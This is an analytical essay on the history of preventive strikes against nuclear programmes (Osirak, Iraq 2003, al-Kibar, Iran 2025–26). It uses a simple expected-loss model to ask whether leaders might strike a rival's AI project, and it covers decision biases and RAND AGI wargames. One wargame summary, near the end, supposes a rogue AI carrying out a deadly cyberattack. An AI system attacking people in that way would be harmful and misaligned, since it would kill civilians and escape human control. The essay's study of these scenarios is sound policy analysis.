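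North Korea seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the United States waited and an attack now would risk nuclear retaliation against Seoul, Tokyo or perhaps an American city. But people who regret that Clinton didn't bomb Yongbyon often compare today's arsenal with a clean strike, and nobody can be sure the strike would have stayed clean. Attacking was already dangerous in 1994, when conventional weapons alone could have made a war terribly destructive. The freeze negotiated that year also held for eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's programme. When it broke down, Clinton's successors had to decide what to do, and they didn't strike either.

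## When have governments struck on uncertain evidence?

The United States left China's nuclear plants alone in 1964 and North Korea's in 1994, but governments have also bombed nuclear programmes that they understood only in part. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps listed the attacks that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000, and looked for what predicted them. (This is the same Kreps who argues for a faster, more open AI race.)

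### Counting attacks, and plans for attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps found 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 in which a state tried to delay the bomb by using force against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons programme. Most came during wars that had already begun, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and the bombing of Iraq in 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) name only two peacetime attacks up to that point, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

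Their definition depends on the attacker's purpose, which is often debatable. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a broader campaign against economic targets, and an American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 as punishment for obstructing inspectors. A researcher who left out these attacks would have a shorter list and might find different causes.

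Fuhrmann also describes plans that governments dropped. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant, and Washington didn't respond positively.

A history of violent conflict between the two states was one predictor of an attack. Its estimated coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Past violence and attacks are very probably associated, but the strength of the link is uncertain, as one would expect with so few attacks. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same result. That rules out a calculation error but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified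 the cases.

Governments were also much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian state's programme than a democracy's. In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Some individual decisions seem to conflict with this finding. Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from attacking Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. Perhaps leaders accept serious consequences when they are frightened enough of the target, and American leaders were never quite that afraid of a Chinese or North Korean bomb.

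The list also has a selection problem. An air raid is hard to miss, but a plan that nobody carried out gets onto the list only if a document or witness later reveals it. A president who dismissed the idea in a single conversation would leave no record. The missing cases are therefore mostly cases of restraint, and dividing the attacks by the recorded plans would exaggerate how often worried governments strike. The records are also uneven across countries. Historians have far more material on what Kennedy considered doing to China than on any attacks Mao considered.

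Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied whether attacks worked, and their findings complicate the case for waiting. The peacetime raids caused modest delays, and they came well before the target was close to a bomb. At that stage the attacker has the weakest evidence and legal case.

### Israel and Osirak, 1981

Israel waited several years before it bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. During that time it pressed France to stop helping, approached Iran in 1977 about a joint attack, and probably sabotaged reactor parts in a French warehouse in 1979. Iranian jets attacked the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on June 7, 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

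Israel's leaders believed they had a deadline. According to Ideas for Peace's *Challenging International Law*, the government said it planned the attack when it learned that the reactor was a month from completion. It argued that bombing a working reactor would release large amounts of radiation. In the running example, this means q jumps to nearly 1 on a date the leader can foresee. The deadline may have been less firm than they believed. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982, rejected the claim that attacking it after start-up would have spread fallout over Baghdad.

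Prime Minister Menachem Begin had a second deadline, an election on June 30, and he doubted his opponent would order the raid. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services were less convinced that the raid was urgent and had pressed him to call it off.

But Begin thought Israel's survival was at stake. If Israel had stood by while Saddam Hussein built a few bombs, he said afterwards, "this country and this people would have been lost". He also had reason to expect little retaliation, because Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* concludes that Israel suffered no real consequences, although the UN Security Council condemned the raid. With C at 5 instead of 40 and L still at 100, a strike that is certain to work is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.05, so Begin could have thought an Iraqi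 bomb quite unlikely and still preferred to attack.

It is less clear whether the raid worked. American documents released in 2021 suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already quietly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use under international inspection, and some scholars doubt that it was well suited to making weapons plutonium.

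Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait stopped him.

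This contradicts the running example's assumption that a failed strike leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose Iraq had a 20% chance of getting the bomb if Israel left it alone, and a 30% chance after the raid. The raid would then have added 10 to Israel's expected loss, on top of C. In the simple rule, s would be −0.5, and no strike with a negative s is worth making, however small C is.

Those percentages are invented, and the raid has serious defenders. Without it, Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway, and he would have had a reactor to help him. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 war with Iraq, later thanked the Israeli air force commander of 1981 for making that war easier. The delay may well have been worthwhile even if the long-run danger grew, but Israel couldn't have known in 1981 that somebody else would deal with the remaining danger.

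### The United States and Iraq, 2003

After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq's covert programme was much further along than Western intelligence had believed. American analysts learned that Saddam could hide a weapons programme from them, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 made officials even less willing to trust reassuring reports. By 2002 many of them treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

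In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They judged that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for them, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* also blames the administration of George W. Bush for exaggerating and distorting the intelligence it received.

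In late 2001, Cheney, by then vice-president, was discussing whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, he said that if there was even a 1% chance of it, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Cheney wasn't talking about Iraq, and the invasion had several motives, but Suskind presents the doctrine as a guide to much of the administration's later response to such threats.

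The doctrine treats a 1% chance as a certainty, which goes further than the ordinary point that a small chance of a huge loss can matter a great deal. With p at 0.01, L at 100 and C at 40, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1, which is less than the cost of the war, so a leader should hold back. Treating the 1% as a certainty raises the expected loss to 100, so the leader attacks. To reach the same decision without changing p, L would have to be more than 4,000, or 100 times the cost of the war.

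Even then, the doctrine is wrong about waiting. If L is 10,000, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100, so striking now is better, with a loss of 40. But if a perfect signal is due in six months and a strike will still be possible then, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. Waiting remains better than striking now until the chance of losing the option to strike reaches about 40%. A leader who acts as if p were 1 will miss the benefit of waiting, because information has no value to someone who is already certain.

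In Iraq, UN inspectors were already gathering evidence. They had returned in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors might have missed something, as their predecessors had. But Iraq could hardly have built a bomb in the next six months with inspectors in the country and American aircraft patrolling much of its airspace.

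Bush had argued the previous October that the United States couldn't wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Washington also faced a nearer deadline of its own making, since it had assembled an invasion force in the Gulf and preferred not to fight in the summer heat. Keeping the troops there would have cost money and reduced readiness somewhat. The invasion led to an occupation that lasted until 2011, in which about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died. The administration had badly underestimated C as well as overestimating p. It had expected a short war, and Cheney had predicted that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators.

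### Syria's reactor, 2007

Four years later, Israel showed Washington photographs of a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. CIA director Michael Hayden had a team examine the evidence for months. A participant quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011) recalled that Hayden reported high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear technology for ten years. He had only low confidence that the building was part of a weapons programme.

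"Low confidence" describes the evidence, not how likely Hayden thought a weapons programme was. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, the CIA could not find the team that would turn the reactor's product into a warhead. American officials said in 2008 that they believed the reactor was for weapons even though the physical evidence was thin. This distinction may explain why Hayden seems to contradict himself in Ynetnews' *I was sure if we didn't strike Syria's nuclear reactor, Israel would*, which reports that he told Bush the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

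Bush wouldn't attack on that basis. In his memoir, quoted in TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'*, he recalls telling Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert that he needed his intelligence agencies to "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Fuhrmann quotes another passage in which Bush calls the bombing militarily straightforward but expects "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning. So s was high, but he worried about C and the quality of the evidence. Brookings connects his caution with the failure in Iraq, after which neither he nor his spies could easily win support for another war based on disputed intelligence.

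In a meeting on June 17, 2007, only Cheney favoured an American attack on Syria's reactor, according to former White House official Elliott Abrams in The JC's *Assad has no atomic bomb. Thank Israel*. When Bush proposed going to the United Nations instead, Olmert answered that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor. Hudson Institute's *Red Light, Green Light* describes almost complete agreement among Israeli leaders that they had to destroy the reactor before it started operating, though the defence minister, Ehud Barak, disputed the timing. Israeli aircraft bombed it on September 6.

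The two governments had the same photographs. Suppose that both put the chance of a Syrian bomb at 0.5 and the loss from a strike at 20. If L, the loss from a Syrian bomb, is 30 for the distant United States and 200 for Israel, Syria's small neighbour, then doing nothing has an expected loss of 15 for Washington and 100 for Israel, so Washington holds back and Israel attacks. They can reach different decisions without either having misread the intelligence. Better photographs might have satisfied Bush's standard of proof, but Israel would still have had more to lose from a Syrian bomb because it is so close to Syria.

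Washington's restraint also risked less than it seems. Hayden was sure that Israel would attack if the United States didn't, so Bush was mostly choosing which country would bomb the Syrian reactor, not whether to let it operate.

CIA analysts had feared an all-out war, but Syria didn't retaliate. Israel said nothing in public, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that little had happened. Syria bulldozed what remained of the reactor, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid. The jihadist group Islamic State later seized much of eastern Syria, and even critics of preventive attacks might be glad that it found no reactor there.

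Osirak and al-Kibar were unusually favourable targets. Iraq and Syria had each put the essential part of their nuclear programme in one building, neither country was close to a bomb, and each attack lasted only minutes.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, mainly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war against each other. That reason no longer held after the two countries openly attacked each other's territory in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread its programme over several sites, might have secret ones, and had the engineers to rebuild without foreign help.

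The intelligence about Iran's capability was good, and the dispute was about what Iran meant to do with it. *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026), from the American website FactCheck.org, sets out the record. In March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. In May, the IAEA reported no credible sign of a continuing secret weapons programme, and serious concern about uranium enriched to 60%. (Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.)

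President Donald Trump said in June 2025 that Iran was "very close" to a weapon. Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 21. Earlier Israeli strikes had weakened Iran's air defences, and CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* suggests that the opportunity might have been brief because Tehran would almost certainly have rebuilt them. June 2025 could therefore have looked like a better time to strike than June 2026 even if Iran was not close to a bomb.

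Iran's leaders tried to get the benefits of a bomb without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that being close to a weapon failed to protect them, and that from 2023 to 2025 Iran's security worsened as its nuclear capability grew. Its leaders had concluded that flaunting the programme might invite an attack, so they tried to lower tensions while quietly moving closer to a weapon. A programme in this state is advanced enough to alarm an enemy but cannot yet deter it, and a rival's AI project could spend some time in the same position.

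Trump said the June strikes had "obliterated" the programme at the sites they hit. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated early on that they had delayed a possible Iranian bomb by less than six months, according to *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions*. A few days later, the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told FactCheck.org that fully rebuilding the enrichment plants would take years. These estimates can differ partly because they measure different things. A country that still has its enriched uranium may be able to make one bomb long before it has repaired its plants.

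Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where that uranium is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate is 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, as of June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that much of it lies under the bombed complex at Isfahan but can't establish how much there is now or in what form. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites as of November 19, 2026.

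In the running example, a leader gains information by waiting and no longer needs it after a strike. In Iran, however, the strike destroyed much of the information. Before it, inspectors could estimate the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. Seventeen months later, the attackers were asking to be let back in to find out what they had achieved, and anyone considering another attack had worse evidence than before the first.

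### Three reasons for the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during negotiations. Trump said in an address that the objective was "eliminating imminent threats" from Iran (Fortune, *Trump urges Iranians to take over your government*, 2026). Two days later, he said it was the "last best chance to strike". Reuters' *Ordered Iran strikes to thwart Tehran's nuclear, missile programs* (2026) noted that he gave no evidence that the threat was imminent.

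Trump's first argument was that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. Kimball found no evidence of this from the IAEA, in commercial satellite pictures or in what the intelligence agencies had shown Congress. Satellites had recorded repairs at two of the sites, but some experts thought the repairs were an attempt to assess the damage. A week before the war, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said that Iran was probably a week from having material for a bomb. Experts told FactCheck.org that enriching the material would take months and making a weapon would take longer, though their estimates were also uncertain without inspections.

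Another argument was that Iranian missiles could "soon" reach the United States. Sceptics pointed to a 2025 Defense Intelligence Agency report, which said Iran could have a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 if it chose to build one. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, thought many people were misreading the report, because the agency had assessed what threats a planned missile defence would face in 2035, not how soon Iran could build a first missile. He estimated that would take at least two or three years, which is much sooner than 2035 but not imminent. PBS's *Fact-checking statements made by Trump to justify U.S. strikes on Iran* cites Gary Samore, a former White House official, who thought Iran was concentrating on missiles with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres, a fifth of the distance to Washington.

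Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the most interesting case for haste. He said that in a year or a year and a half, Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about it. This is an almost pure example of a closing window, and it doesn't depend on Iran being near a bomb. But by Rubio's own estimate, at least a year remained. A leader who expected useful information from inspectors or the talks within six months could have waited for it and still attacked before Iran crossed the line. Rubio could answer that every month of missile production made an attack more dangerous. That is true, and the added danger would have to be weighed against the value of six months of negotiation.

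Experience probably made the war look less dangerous than it was. In June 2025, Iran responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within days. But the 2026 attack had much larger aims. It killed Khamenei on the first day, and Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. The regime had little to gain from restraint if it expected its enemies to overthrow it.

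Iran attacked American bases and Gulf states and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. Thousands of people have died. Ceasefires in April and June broke down, and the conflict was still unresolved in early December. The Pentagon estimated that military operations and replacing equipment and munitions had cost $48.3 billion by November 13 (ABC News, *Iran war costs surpass $48B*, 2026). That excludes damage to American bases, for which Congress was still demanding a figure. According to a Pentagon watchdog, the war had also strained American weapons stockpiles (AP, 2026). The United States would also want those weapons in a war with China.

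It is too early to say whether the war achieved its aims, partly because nobody can inspect the sites. But attacks on one country within nine months led to outcomes ranging from a twelve-day exchange to a regional war, which is a reason to be wary of putting a single number on C.

### What changes when the target has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked them. Fuhrmann found that governments had occasionally considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. The only such attack he records came in 1991, when Iraq, already losing a war, fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona and missed by a long way.

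The finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers comes from cases in which the target couldn't destroy the attacker's cities, so it would be a mistake to extend it to the United States and China. At p = 0.2, L = 100 and s = 1, a strike is better than doing nothing by 15 if it leads to losses of 5 for the attacker, but worse by 20 if it leads to losses of 40. A leader could be as worried about a rival's AI as Begin was about Osirak, and as ready to attack weak states on thin evidence, and still have good reason to leave the rival alone.

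Nuclear weapons don't make a country immune from attack. Iran has fired missiles at Israel several times since 2024, and in May 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases for a few days. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these exchanges, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic estimates of C. But neither side was trying to take away what the other saw as its future as a great power.

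The factors that predicted past attacks are only partly reassuring about the United States and China. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, though that was more than seventy years ago, and an American president would face an authoritarian rival. China would face a democracy, and every non-nuclear state on Fuhrmann's list of attacks was undemocratic. Still, Beijing is unlikely to find the American system of government as reassuring as Fuhrmann's argument about democracies would suggest. Israel also carried out all the peacetime attacks up to 2012. It was a small country that feared for its existence and had a superpower's backing, so those attacks are weaker evidence of how great powers would behave.

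A data centre also has no obvious equivalent of the day a reactor is fuelled. In 1981 and 2007, Israel could plan around that physical event and put off its decision until shortly before it. For AI, the deadline would more likely resemble Rubio's line of immunity, a forecast that officials can move forwards or back and that outsiders can't check.

The evidence on a rival's AI project would probably resemble the evidence on al-Kibar. An intelligence chief could have high confidence that a building in Inner Mongolia was training a very large model but low confidence that the result would be decisive. Bush's standard would rule out an attack, while Olmert's would permit one if the leader believed the country's survival was at stake. In 2007, Bush could apply the stricter standard knowing that Israel would probably act against the reactor anyway. No ally would bomb China on America's behalf,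 so a president who declined to strike would have to accept whatever the building produced.

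## Do psychology and politics make leaders wait longer than they should?

A president who does not strike a rival's data centre may have weighed the evidence well or may be putting off an unpleasant decision. Delay is a bias only when it exceeds what the option value of waiting justifies. In the running example, a leader with p = 0.6 and a perfect signal due in six months should wait if the chance that the window closes (q) is below 0.44. Waiting at q = 0.6 would therefore show a bias towards delay, and attacking at q = 0.2 would show a bias towards haste.

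Historians can't apply this test to a real decision, because nobody knows what p and q were. They can look at the reasons leaders gave, and psychologists can test whether people make similar mistakes in simpler choices.

### Sticking with the current policy

Most experiments on decision-making use students, but *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with other people on decision tasks. The politicians were more likely to keep a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

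That shows a preference for the current policy, but not that the preference was a mistake. A field experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, *Heads or Tails* (2021), came closer to testing this. People who couldn't make up their minds used a coin toss on a website as advice. For important decisions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, those whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss favored carrying on as before. This suggests that many of the participants had been waiting too long. But they had volunteered because they were already close to changing something. A leader also can't take back a war, whereas someone who regrets leaving a job can usually find another.

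People also tend to judge harm from an action more severely than the same harm from inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron described a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a dish that will make him ill. In one version he recommends the dish, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. About two-thirds of the students in the study thought recommending it was worse, although the intention and the result were the same. If a leader counts harm from a war they started at one and a half times its real size, C rises from 40 to 60, and the break-even belief under the simple rule rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

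These habits can also push leaders towards attack. Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians were more inclined than other people to persist with a failing course after investing in it. A government that has spent two years sabotaging a rival's project, or has already moved bombers into range, may therefore see stopping as the drastic option.

### Threats over the horizon

In *Over the Horizon*, a study of how great powers respond to rising rivals, Edelstein (2017) describes "now-or-later dilemmas". Britain faced one in the 1920s, when it could spend resources on constraining Germany at once or leave the problem for later. It was preoccupied with its economy and chose to wait. Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, also chose patience, and the two countries cooperated more than one would expect of a declining power and a resentful rising one.

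Edelstein also examines the rise of Germany in the late nineteenth century, the rise of the United States, and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. Preventive wars are rarer than the commitment problem would suggest. *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a review by the political scientist Albert Wolf for the Modern War Institute, summarises Edelstein's explanation that leaders who heavily discount the future tend to ignore long-term shifts in power and take the short-term gains from cooperation.

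Wolf's main complaint is that the book gives no way to measure a leader's time horizon. This is a serious problem because a historian could infer a short horizon from a leader's cooperation and then use that horizon to explain the cooperation. Edelstein joked to Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that he had to "plead guilty to seeing them everywhere", and said he didn't know whether horizons belong to states or to individual leaders.

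His cases don't show that the waiting was excessive, either. Britain accommodated the United States and gained an ally, and it accommodated Germany and later had to fight Hitler. British leaders couldn't have known which rising power would become an ally and which an enemy, so patience may have been reasonable both times. These shifts in power took decades, but if AI forecasts for 2027 are right, the danger might arrive within a president's current term, when it would be much harder to ignore.

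Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, explain how discounting can cause delay that is clearly a mistake. In the standard economic model, people discount the future at a constant rate, so they don't change their minds merely because a date gets closer. But in experiments, people discount steeply between now and the near future, and much less between one future date and another. A simple model of this multiplies every future cost by the same fraction, β, and leaves today's costs unchanged.

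Suppose that p = 0.9, no new information is coming, and the window has a 20% chance of closing every six months. Striking now means a loss of 40. Planning to strike in six months means an expected loss of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50, so the leader should act now. But if β is 0.7, the future loss of 50 feels like 35, and the leader postpones. In six months the choice is the same, and the leader postpones again, sincerely intending to strike next time. After three postponements, there is a 49% chance that the window has closed. The delay is biased even if the leader's estimate of the danger never changes.

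Streich and Levy apply their model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and find that steep discounting of the near future makes cooperation harder. Edelstein finds that short horizons make cooperation with a rising power easier. Both can be right, because impatient people favour whichever course has the better immediate results. Cheating in a prisoner's dilemma brings an immediate gain, while containing a rising power brings an immediate burden. A strike on a nuclear power is usually like containment in this respect, so impatience usually favours waiting, but a leader who expected a quick raid to win an election might be impatient to attack.

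### Blame, advisers and allies

A leader who expects blame only for starting a needless war has an incentive to wait too long. Suppose this blame would feel like an additional loss of 30. At p = 0.6, the leader's expected loss from striking now would then be 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 52, while the country's would still be 40. Waiting for a perfect signal avoids needless wars, so the expected loss from waiting is still 24 + 36q for both. The leader therefore waits at any q up to about 0.78, although the country would be better off with an immediate strike once q passes 0.44.

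Lyndon Johnson faced an election in 1964, and after Iraq the Bush administration had good reason to fear blame for another war based on mistaken intelligence. But leaders can also expect blame for a disaster they failed to prevent. After September 11, American officials were probably more afraid of missing a threat than of overreacting to one. This bias can reverse within a few years, depending on which kind of mistake the public remembers.

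Divided advisers can also cause delay, though this depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose three advisers judge the rival's project independently, and each is as accurate as the weak signal used earlier, recognising 70% of decisive projects and wrongly condemning 20% of harmless ones. With p = 0.6, the results are:

| Advisers who must favour a strike | Decisive projects struck | Harmless projects struck | Expected loss |
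|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser alone decides | 70% | 20% | 38.0 |
| Two of three | 78% | 10% | 33.4 |
| All three | 34% | 1% | 47.8 |

Consulting three people improves the decision if a majority is enough to approve a strike. If each has a veto, the government almost never starts a needless war, but it misses most of the dangerous projects and would do better to strike at once, for a loss of 40. Real advisers read the same reports and talk to each other, so a second opinion helps less than it does in the table. A determined leader can also overrule them, as Menachem Begin did when his intelligence chiefs opposed the Osirak raid.

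Law and alliances slowed a planned American attack on Syria in August 2013, after a sarin attack killed many people near Damascus. Britain's House of Commons voted against military action by 285 to 272. Two days later, President Barack Obama said he would ask Congress for authorisation, although he believed he could act without it. Before Congress decided, Russia helped arrange a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

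Obama intended the attack on Syria to punish and deter, so this isn't a case of preventive war, but it shows why constraints are hard to count as bias. The delay made room for a deal that removed far more of Syria's chemical weapons than the planned raids could have, though Syria kept some capability and used sarin again in 2017. Breaking the law or losing an ally is also a real drawback of striking, and a leader who holds back for that reason may just have a higher estimate of C.

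### When leaders expect to lose

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000. People who expect to lose will often take a bad gamble if it gives them some chance of losing nothing.

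Political scientists often cite this as a reason to expect preventive wars. But prospect theory predicts that leaders will gamble when they face a certain loss, and either war or restraint could be the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman published a more precise version in 1992, with values estimated from their subjects' choices. Applying those values to a leader who must strike now or never gives opposite results in the following two cases:

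| How the leader sees the choice | Certain loss | Gamble | Better on average | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War is certain to be costly, and the AI may be harmless | Strike: 40 | Hold back: 45% chance of losing 100 | Strike | Hold back |
| Decline is certain, and war may prevent it | Hold back: 50 | Strike: 60% chance of losing 100 | Hold back | Strike |

In both cases, the leader makes the worse choice to keep some hope of avoiding a loss. Sheffer and colleagues found that framing strongly affected politicians' attitudes to risk too, so an adviser might change a president's decision just by describing the same estimates differently.

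The political scientist Jack Levy has used prospect theory to explain why declining states might take excessive risks to avoid further losses. He has also stressed how hard the theory is to test on historical cases. Laboratory researchers tell their subjects what counts as a loss, but historians have to work out what a leader considered normal, and they may be tempted to infer this from the decision they are trying to explain.

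Japan in 1941 is the usual example. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and then cut off its oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last less than two years in a war. In September, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation that was dangerous but might save him. Japan could have recovered its oil supply by accepting American demands, including withdrawal from China, but its leaders saw their conquests there as already theirs and couldn't bear to lose them.

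Nagano's argument is also consistent with a rational response to a closing window, since every month of waiting used up oil and gave the United States time to rearm. That explains why Japan, if it was going to attack at all, attacked in December rather than later. Prospect theory helps explain why its leaders accepted such poor odds. That August, young officials at the government's Total War Research Institute had simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo Hideki, the army minister, who became prime minister two months later, dismissed their work as a theoretical exercise.

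*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that the United States or China might similarly fear subjugation if it thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence. A leader with that fear fits the second row of the table, while one who expects AI to be just another industry in which the rival does well fits the first and may not consider a strike at all.

### Fear, confidence and deadlines

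Leaders can also rush because they overrate the danger. An extreme version is Cheney's advice to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, which removes any reason to wait for information. Like Mueller, RAND's Jim Mitre thinks beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, so a persuasive but mistaken briefing on first-mover advantage could be as dangerous as a real breakthrough.

Overconfidence about a strike has a similar effect. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues, volunteers played the leaders of countries in a computerised conflict. The players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. The researchers didn't randomly assign overconfidence, so another trait, such as aggressiveness, might explain both the overconfidence and the attacks. But overconfidence could matter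 a lot. If a strike has a 50% chance of working and the generals say 80%, the break-even belief falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

A deadline may be the easiest way to hurry a leader, because an adviser can invoke one without exaggerating the danger or the strike's prospects. Persuading the leader that this is the last chance to strike raises q from, say, 0.2 to 1, which lowers the belief needed to strike at once from 0.77 to 0.40.

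Officials often have some control over these dates. In September 1941, Japan's leaders gave diplomacy until early October, and later extended the deadline to the end of November. Japan was running out of oil, but its leaders chose the exact dates. A leader presented with a deadline should ask what physically changes on that day, and whether the same advisers have announced a last chance before.

### What players do in strategic games

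Researchers have run many simulated AGI crises because they cannot test a president in a real one. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, 10 to 16 players act as members of the National Security Council and have two hours to advise the president on an AI crisis. They receive news in two rounds. Rich Girven reported 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

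In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They are then told that an American company says it has crossed the threshold and wants government support. Predd and colleagues found that players who believed the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted more aggressive action, quickly enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The players had the same briefing, so their recommendations depended largely on what they already believed about p and L.

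*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that opens with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players wanted to confront China if it was to blame and cooperate with China if rogue AI was, so they asked for better evidence. Meanwhile, they looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

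The Republic of Agora (2025) describes an earlier set of games on cyberattacks that produced a similar split. Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they weren't sure that a government was behind the attack. In the game about Russia, one security firm blamed Moscow with high confidence, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency hadn't decided. Some players still wanted to accuse Russia publicly and start retaliating.

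People therefore tend to slow down when they are unsure whom to hit, but they hurry when they are unsure what will hit them next. A leader who suspects a rival's AI project knows whom to hit, so these games give less reason to expect hesitation than they first appear to.

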